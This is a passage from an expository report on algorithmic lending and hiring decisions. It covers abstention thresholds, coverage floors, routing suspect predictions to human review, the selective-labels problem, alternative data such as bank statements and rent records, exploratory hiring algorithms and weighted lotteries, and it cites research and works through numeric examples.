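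In predictions of crime rates for 1,994 American communities, the same method lowered the error by 15% for communities where at least a fifth of residents were Black and raised it by 37% for the others. The second group started with a much lower error, but the increase was large enough to raise the overall average.

Neither sufficiency nor monotonic selective risk limits how many people go without a prediction. A group's accuracy could improve with each reduction in coverage, even as coverage fell to 10%. These methods protect people from bad decisions, but a lender that also wants to limit how many people get no decision needs a minimum coverage level or a penalty for abstaining.

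### Sending suspect predictions to review

Lenders and colleagues keep the total number of abstentions the same but change who gets them. Their system looks for patterns of possible discrimination, such as a model that mostly predicts low incomes for Black women in their thirties who work in management, but not for other managers of that age. When a new person fits such a pattern, the system compares them with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from all other groups. If high incomes are much more common among the white men, it treats a prediction of low income as suspect.

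| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspect | Keep it | Abstain |
| Suspect | Abstain | Reverse it |

A reviewer sees why the system abstained. In one case, many of the white men similar to the woman had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. In another, the men had the same education and hours as the woman, which gives the reviewer grounds to override the prediction.

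The researchers compared this system with ordinary abstention on income data, with the model deciding about 80% of cases. Ordinary abstention raised one type of model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, but it lowered the rate of missed high earners only among white men. The gap in that rate between white men and Black women reached about 40 percentage points. The new system cut the largest gap between groups to about 20 points and was 80% accurate. On records of criminal defendants, both systems were 65% accurate, and the new one narrowed the gaps less than it had on the income data.

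Sending suspect cases to reviewers is a sensible use of their time, because they would otherwise never see a confident mistake. But when the review budget is fixed, each suspect case takes the place of an uncertain one. Some uncertain applicants then get an automatic decision, and if the prediction is also suspect, the system reverses it without anyone reading the file.

### Equal coverage that helps nobody

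A lender could equalise coverage by lowering group A's to group B's 50%. In the example, 320 people in group A would lose their instant decision and nobody in group B would gain one. Minimising the error rate among decided cases encourages this, because the cases dropped from group A are the ones the system is most likely to get wrong. A floor on coverage removes the incentive to lower group A's coverage, because doing so does not help group B reach the minimum.

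Choosing at random which predictions to act on would equalise coverage between groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that a shared threshold gives groups equal coverage at every setting only if the confidence score is independent of group. Adding random noise to the score moves it towards independence, but makes it worse at identifying correct predictions. They therefore ask whether a new score narrows the coverage gap while adding fewer errors than noise would.

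One test used three models that classify pictures by matching them with written descriptions, with a target of 80% coverage. It compared two confidence scores. The first measured how far the best match led the runner-up, and the second measured only the strength of the best match. On the Waterbirds pictures, switching to the second score reduced the gap between overall coverage and coverage of the least-covered group from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. The error rate among decided cases rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, a better trade-off than using noise.

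On a larger collection of pictures in six settings, the effect of the same switch on the coverage gap ranged from a 0.3-point increase to a 4.3-point decrease. Errors in the worst setting rose by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model, noise gave a better result. The same test would work for loans or jobs, although these figures won't carry over. A lender that reports a smaller coverage gap should also report the change in errors and compare both with what a partial lottery would have achieved.

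### Quick refusals in place of delays

A coverage floor counts an automatic refusal as a success. Suppose 60 people in group B are newly above the threshold, and the model predicts that 40 will repay and 20 will default. If three quarters of each set of predictions are correct, 30 people who would repay get loans, and 5 others who would repay are refused.

If the lender had referred all 60, and 60% of them had given up (the drop-out rate assumed for groups A and B in the previous section), 18 of the 30 and 3 of the 5 would have ended up without a loan. Even a perfect reviewer could have helped only the remaining 12 and 2. Deciding automatically therefore prevents 18 good payers from missing out on a loan by giving up, but denies 2 others the chance to get one through review.

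The lender can avoid those two losses by lowering group B's threshold only for approvals. The 40 people predicted to repay get loans, 10 of whom default, and the other 20 still get a review. Group B's coverage is then 70%, below the 80% floor, but its good payers are better off than if the lender met the floor.

### Legal limits and missing labels

Separate thresholds for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, are legally risky. Under Britain's Equality Act, a threshold that depends on sex invites a claim of direct discrimination, which a single threshold usually avoids. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A confidence threshold isn't quite the same as a cutoff score, but an employer that varied it by race would risk a lawsuit.

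Keeping one threshold isn't safe either if Sargeant and colleagues are right that it can be indirect discrimination. A lender that wants to avoid both problems could use a method that needs group labels only during training:

| Method | When it needs group labels | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schreuder and Chzhen | For every decision | Exact share of each group left undecided |
| Yin and colleagues | In training | Maximum share of each group left undecided |
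| Lee and colleagues | In training | Each group's accuracy as abstention rises |
| Shah and colleagues | In training | Each group's error as abstention rises |
| Lenders and colleagues | For every decision | Total abstentions, and which suspect cases they include |

Training still requires group labels for past applicants, which many lenders and employers don't have. They can guess ethnicity from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, but this will put some people in the wrong group. They could instead set floors by type of record, such as no credit file or a long gap in employment, which would also cover the returning carer.

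### People who belong to no named group

O'Neill and Costello go further and check every combination of recorded facts. For each combination, their classifier tests whether giving everyone who shares it the same prediction is statistically consistent with past outcomes. It abstains only if the evidence rules out both predictions. For example, if 50 of 100 people with identical records repaid, either prediction would be wrong for half of them.

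Under this rule, the classifier does not abstain just because few past applicants resemble someone. If only three resembled the carer and two of them repaid, the evidence is too weak to rule out either answer, so the classifier relies on larger groups that share some of her characteristics. On census, COMPAS and bank-marketing data, it was more accurate than the standard models on the subgroups where it gave a prediction. But the larger groups may be a poor guide to the carer, in which case she gets a wrong decision instead of a delay.

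A lender could also penalise the worst individual losses without defining any groups. Let $\ell(x)$ be the chance that applicant $x$ would repay but ends up without a loan. The lender would minimise

$$\text{average cost} + \rho \times \big(\text{average } \ell(x) \text{ among the 15\% with the highest } \ell(x)\big)$$

where $\rho$ sets how much the worst-off count. No published screening method appears to use a penalty of this kind, but the imaginary lender shows how it would work. At a threshold of 0.8, suppose 40% of undecided applicants give up and a loan officer judges the rest correctly. The worst-off 150 people are those with a 0.70 probability of repaying, who each have a 28% chance of being good payers without a loan.

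Approving all 150 would lower the figure for the next worst-off 150 to about 19%, but would add 45 bad loans. Halving the drop-out rate would lower it to 14% with no extra bad loans, so the penalty gives the lender a reason to improve its reviews as well as its threshold.

The weakness is that $\ell(x)$ comes from the model's own probabilities. If a man's file mistakenly contains a stranger's default, the model might give him a 0.05 probability of repaying. The formula would then put his expected loss at 5% and rank him among the people least in need of help, even if he has never missed a payment.

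## When is it better to gather information than to move the threshold?

Moving a threshold changes what a lender does about its uncertainty, but it gives the lender no new information about the applicant. That information is hard to get because a lender sees whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that employers have the same problem, since they see job performance only for the people they hire.

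### Why the uncertainty lasts

Suppose newly arrived professionals repay 85% of the time, and two lenders approve anyone with an estimated chance of repaying of at least 80%. Each starts by lending to 25 of these professionals. At one lender, 23 repay (92%), so it keeps lending, and later results bring its estimate down towards 85%. At the other, only 19 repay (76%), so it stops approving new arrivals. Its estimate then stays at 76% because it gets no new results to correct it.

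*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that have no prejudice, hire from equally skilled groups, and can see the results of all past hires. Each firm hires the candidate who looks best. If the groups are the same size, the average loss from misjudging people shrinks towards zero. If one group is smaller, firms sometimes underestimate it early on and then hardly ever hire from it, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation. Because this can happen, the expected total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires.

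The lender can't find the mistake from its own records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model accepts only people with one value of a characteristic, and all of them have good outcomes. The model never collects outcomes for anyone else, however long it runs.

Lowering a confidence threshold breaks the loop only if the lender approves more applicants, because it observes repayment only on the loans it makes. If it automatically refuses a pharmacist's application, it learns no more about whether the pharmacist would repay than if nobody had opened the file.

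### What a new fact is worth

The imaginary lender has 150 applicants, each with a 0.70 chance of repaying. If a bad loan costs 5 and a lost customer costs 1, it should refuse them all. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that bank statements would show that 100 of them have a 0.95 chance and the other 50 a 0.20 chance.

| What the lender does | Good payers who get a loan | Defaults | Cost to the lender |
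|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| Lowers its cutoff and approves everyone | 105 | 45 | 225 |
| Reads the statements and approves 100 people | 95 | 5 | 35, plus the cost of reading them |

Using the statements helps nearly as many good payers as lowering the cutoff, with one-ninth as many defaults. They are worth collecting if they cost the lender less than about 0.47 per applicant. But if they only split the group into people at 0.75 and 0.65, the lender would still refuse everyone, so the statements would be worth nothing to it.

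Applicants pay too. If 40% of them never send their statements, 38 of the 95 good payers lose their loans.

### Richer data against a lower cutoff

Reich compared these two remedies using a US Census survey. In the sample, 89% of people with at most a high school education reported paying their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016, compared with 93% of people with more education. A model predicted this from total assets, total debt and monthly income recorded two years earlier. It didn't use education, but among people who had paid, it passed a smaller share of the less educated group at every cutoff.

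One remedy lowered the less educated group's cutoff until good payers in both groups had the same chance of approval. The other, which Reich calls affirmative information, kept the cutoff but rescored the less educated group using many more facts about household finances, family structure, food security and participation in social programmes. The average squared error of the group's scores fell from 0.098 to 0.092.

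The three financial facts hardly separated good payers from bad ones, since giving everyone in the group a score of 0.89 would also produce an error of about 0.098. The richer data removed only about 6% of that error.

At first the lower cutoff did more for the less educated group. But a lender that has to make loans it expects to lose money on has a reason to tighten its cutoffs overall. Reich modelled this with a lender that maximises

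$$\text{good borrowers approved} - k \times \text{defaulters approved}$$

Once the lender had adjusted, the lower cutoff raised the less educated group's true positive rate only modestly and reduced the more educated group's, making the two rates equal. Richer data left the more educated group's rate almost unchanged and, except at the lowest values of $k$, raised the less educated group's rate by more than the lower cutoff did. When $k$ reached about 45, the lender that had to equalise the rates could no longer make a profit and stopped lending.

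Reich cautions that data usually cost money to collect, and that they may do less good when the cutoff is lenient, because better information spreads the scores out and pushes some people below the cutoff. The second caveat could apply to many lenders. A lender should approve people whose chance of repaying is above $k/(k+1)$, which exceeds the group's 89% average only when $k$ is above about 8. The imaginary lender's $k$ of 5 gives a cutoff of about 83%, which is lenient for this group.

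In the simulation, the lender also got its extra data for free. Some of that data would be awkward to use, since American law forbids lenders from discriminating against people because their income comes from public assistance.

### Bank accounts, rent and utility bills

The nearest real equivalent is cash-flow data, which records the money going in and out of a bank account. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested it for FinRegLab, an American non-profit, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They built models to predict defaults on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, then simulated a cautious lender with a 3% limit on risk.

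Adding bank data to a standard model of credit records raised the approval rate from 65.2% to 65.7%. Adding it to a traditional credit score raised the rate from 65.2% to 66.2%. Switching to a machine learning model raised the rate to 67.7% without any new data, so a lender may approve more people by analysing its existing records better than by adding bank data. For lenders that accept higher risks, bank data raised approvals by less or lowered them, but it also reduced the number of defaulters approved. This fits Reich's caveat about lenient cutoffs.

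Zhao and Cochran's sample leaned towards people with good scores and higher incomes, and included few with little or no credit history. They expect the benefits would have been larger with more such people, but they can't confirm this with their data. Blattner and Nelson's simulation, in which more precise scores closed about half of an approval gap, suggests that larger benefits are possible, but it assumed the added precision and didn't identify data that could provide it. For small businesses, FinRegLab's *Study Shows Cash Flow Data Can Expand Small Business Lending* (2025) reports that cash-flow data also improved predictions of default when added to owners' credit scores and other traditional information.

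Rent is a more obvious test of whether someone pays on time, but only 13% of American renters had their payments reported to credit bureaus in 2025. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) estimates that reporting could substantially raise the credit scores of 43% of renters, while another 17% would gain only modestly or could lose. Both estimates are based on a Federal Reserve survey, and the 43% is probably too high because Toh treated a low or unknown self-reported score as a sign of a thin file.

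The people who most need credit have the most to gain and to lose. Among renters who had been refused credit, discouraged from applying or driven to lenders outside the mainstream, 48% could gain substantially. But 31% had missed rent payments and had a weak credit score or none, compared with 9% of other renters.

A landlord who reports only on-time payments protects tenants from most of this harm. The Urban Institute tested such reporting in a randomised trial with 269 renters in six subsidised developments and found that it raised the chance of having a credit score by 12 percentage points (Harati 2025, *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*). The trial was short and overlapped with pandemic aid, and a score doesn't guarantee a loan. Toh notes that even with such reporting, many renters would still have scores too low for affordable credit,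 often because they really are poor risks.

A record of late payments can also cost someone a home. *Even the Catch 22s Come with Catch 22s* (2024), by the National Consumer Law Center, quotes an account of landlords rejecting applicants with decent credit scores over a single late rent payment. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters said they were behind on rent, compared with one in nine white renters. Reporting only good payments doesn't completely solve this, because a landlord can guess that a gap means a late payment. The same choice about whether to report late payments applies to utility bills, but there is less evidence here on how reporting those bills would affect approvals.

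Bank statements are more intrusive, since they can show where someone worships or sees a doctor. Making them voluntary offers limited protection. If the 100 strong applicants in the table all share their statements, the lender can infer that anyone who doesn't has a 0.20 chance of repaying. A lender that used to approve the whole group would then reject a good payer who kept their statements private.

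### Accepting people in order to learn

No document will help if the lender doesn't know how to interpret it, because it has never lent to anyone similar. It can learn only by accepting some of these people. One method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), ranks people by an optimistic estimate. In a simple version, if a share $\hat p$ of $n$ similar people succeeded in the past, the score is

$$\hat p + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

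Suppose an employer has interviewed 900 people with unbroken careers and hired 108, but has interviewed only 25 people returning from long career breaks and hired 2.

| | Hired after interview | Bonus for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken career | 12% | 2.1 points | 14.1% |
| Long career break | 8% | 10.6 points | 18.6% |

An ordinary model would select people with unbroken careers for interviews, while the UCB rule starts with the returners. If the returners' hiring rate is still only 8% after 400 interviews, their score drops to 10.7% and the rule switches back to applicants with unbroken careers. If 15% get hired, the returners stay at the top, mostly because of their hiring rate rather than the bonus. The bonus is larger when the employer knows less about a type of applicant, so the courier on whom ten models disagreed would get a larger one than the baker on whom they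 agreed.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose interviewees from those who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. One chose the applicants most likely to be hired. The other added a bonus for records that differed from those in the training data.

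| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one, but both did far better than the recruiters. A version of the exploring algorithm that wasn't given applicants' race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, so exploring is less legally risky than setting a separate threshold for each group.

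Because this was not a live trial, the researchers knew the outcome only for people whom the recruiters had interviewed, and estimated the rest from similar applicants. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record. But the company assigned applications to screeners at random, and the people chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests this wasn't a serious problem.

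The 24.3% may be harder to reproduce. If the algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned only from those five. Its bonuses shrank more slowly than they would in real use, so it may have kept choosing unusual applicants for longer. "Quality" here also means being hired by the company's own managers, who may be biased.

### Who pays for the lesson

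A bad loan costs a lender much more than the staff time an employer spends on an unsuccessful interview, and it leaves the borrower with a default on file. The German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of ordinary approved loans.

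Such loans provide information that data on approved borrowers cannot. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used a random sample of this kind to test the reject inference methods described earlier. Testing those methods only on approved borrowers gave misleading results, and the methods improved the models only modestly. Estimating a model's accuracy across all applicants was more useful, and the researchers suggest that using those estimates to choose an acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%.

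*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that a lender that makes some decisions at random can learn the best rule from its own results in cases where a lender with a fixed cutoff can't. The paper acknowledges that randomly refusing people who will probably repay looks wasteful. A lender can avoid this by approving everyone above its cutoff and a random selection of applicants below it.

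If a lender experiments by lending to 100 applicants with an estimated 70% chance of repaying, and that estimate is right, it loses 80 units more than if it had refused them. If their true repayment rate is 88%, each later applicant like them is worth 0.28 units to the lender, so about 290 of them would cover a loss of that size. A large lender can expect to see that many, but a small one may not.

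Competitors can also benefit from one firm's information without sharing the cost. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a temporary public subsidy for hiring people from groups that firms know little about. In their basic scheme, a hundredfold increase in the number of hires raises the total subsidy only about tenfold. In an improved version, which ends the subsidy once there is enough data, the total barely grows.

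Komiyama and Noda studied the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. The rule gives minority candidates a chance to correct a mistaken estimate of their skill, but it can take an interview away from a skilled majority candidate. Komiyama and Noda think it works better as a temporary measure.

### Drawing lots among uncertain applicants

A lottery can also produce outcomes to learn from, but Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend it mainly on grounds of fairness. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that people can have a claim to something scarce even if others have a slightly stronger one. A weighted lottery gives each person a chance that reflects the strength of their claim, instead of giving nothing to those with the weaker claim.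 Predictions are also uncertain, so under a strict ranking a small error can be enough to guarantee that someone is refused.

Suppose an employer with 100 interview slots gave 50 to the top-ranked applicants and filled the other 50 by lottery from the next 100 applicants. Someone ranked 120th would go from no chance of an interview to about a 50% chance. If five employers used the same ranking but held separate lotteries, that person would miss out at all five only about 3% of the time. However, applicants ranked 51st to 100th would each lose a guaranteed interview.

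Jain and colleagues tested a lottery like this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They imagined offering help to the quarter of people whom a model ranked as most likely to be out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, 63.3% of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. Assigning half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered that figure by only 0.8%.

Another version retrained the model 11 times on different samples. People selected by all 11 models got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of places and the success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, the lottery filled 74% of places and the rate fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

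A third version held a separate lottery for people with unusual records, but it added no places for applicants who are hard to classify, because it shared out only the places that people with unusual records would have won anyway. About 2% of the places went to 20% of the people, so each had roughly a one in 40 chance, compared with one in four for the population as a whole.

The philosopher Brad Hooker argued against Broome that a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. Jain and colleagues accept this for extreme cases, such as a patient with a 99% chance of survival losing a kidney to one with a 1% chance, so they suggest drawing lots only near the cutoff. Another objection is that nobody can measure the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that every allocation method requires a similar judgement.

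Others object that a lottery wastes places on weaker candidates. Jain and colleagues answer that this loss may be illusory because the ranking was uncertain. That is only partly convincing, since their Swiss test found a small loss in real outcomes.

They don't recommend lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, should judge each defendant separately. Lending is also a doubtful case, because a lender without a fixed number of loans doesn't have to refuse one good applicant to accept another, and a loan doesn't benefit someone who can't repay it. The argument for lotteries fits job interviews better.

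### When the outcome itself is unpredictable

None of these methods makes an unpredictable outcome predictable. In one set of American census data that Jain and colleagues cite, 95% of people had recorded characteristics that appeared among both high and low earners. Better questions might tell some of these people apart, but for others the outcome may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

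The lender would learn little from lending to more people like the freelance sound engineer, who has a 60% chance of repaying. If she hasn't signed any contracts for next summer yet, the lender has no more information to collect about her either. The remaining question is who should bear the risk.

With the usual costs, approving her has an expected cost of 2 and refusing her costs 0.6, so the lender will refuse. If a public guarantee covered 80% of the loss on a default, approving her would cost the lender only 0.4. Out of every 100 freelancers like her, 60 would then get a loan and repay it. The guarantor would pay 160 in total for the other 40, each of whom would have a default on their record.
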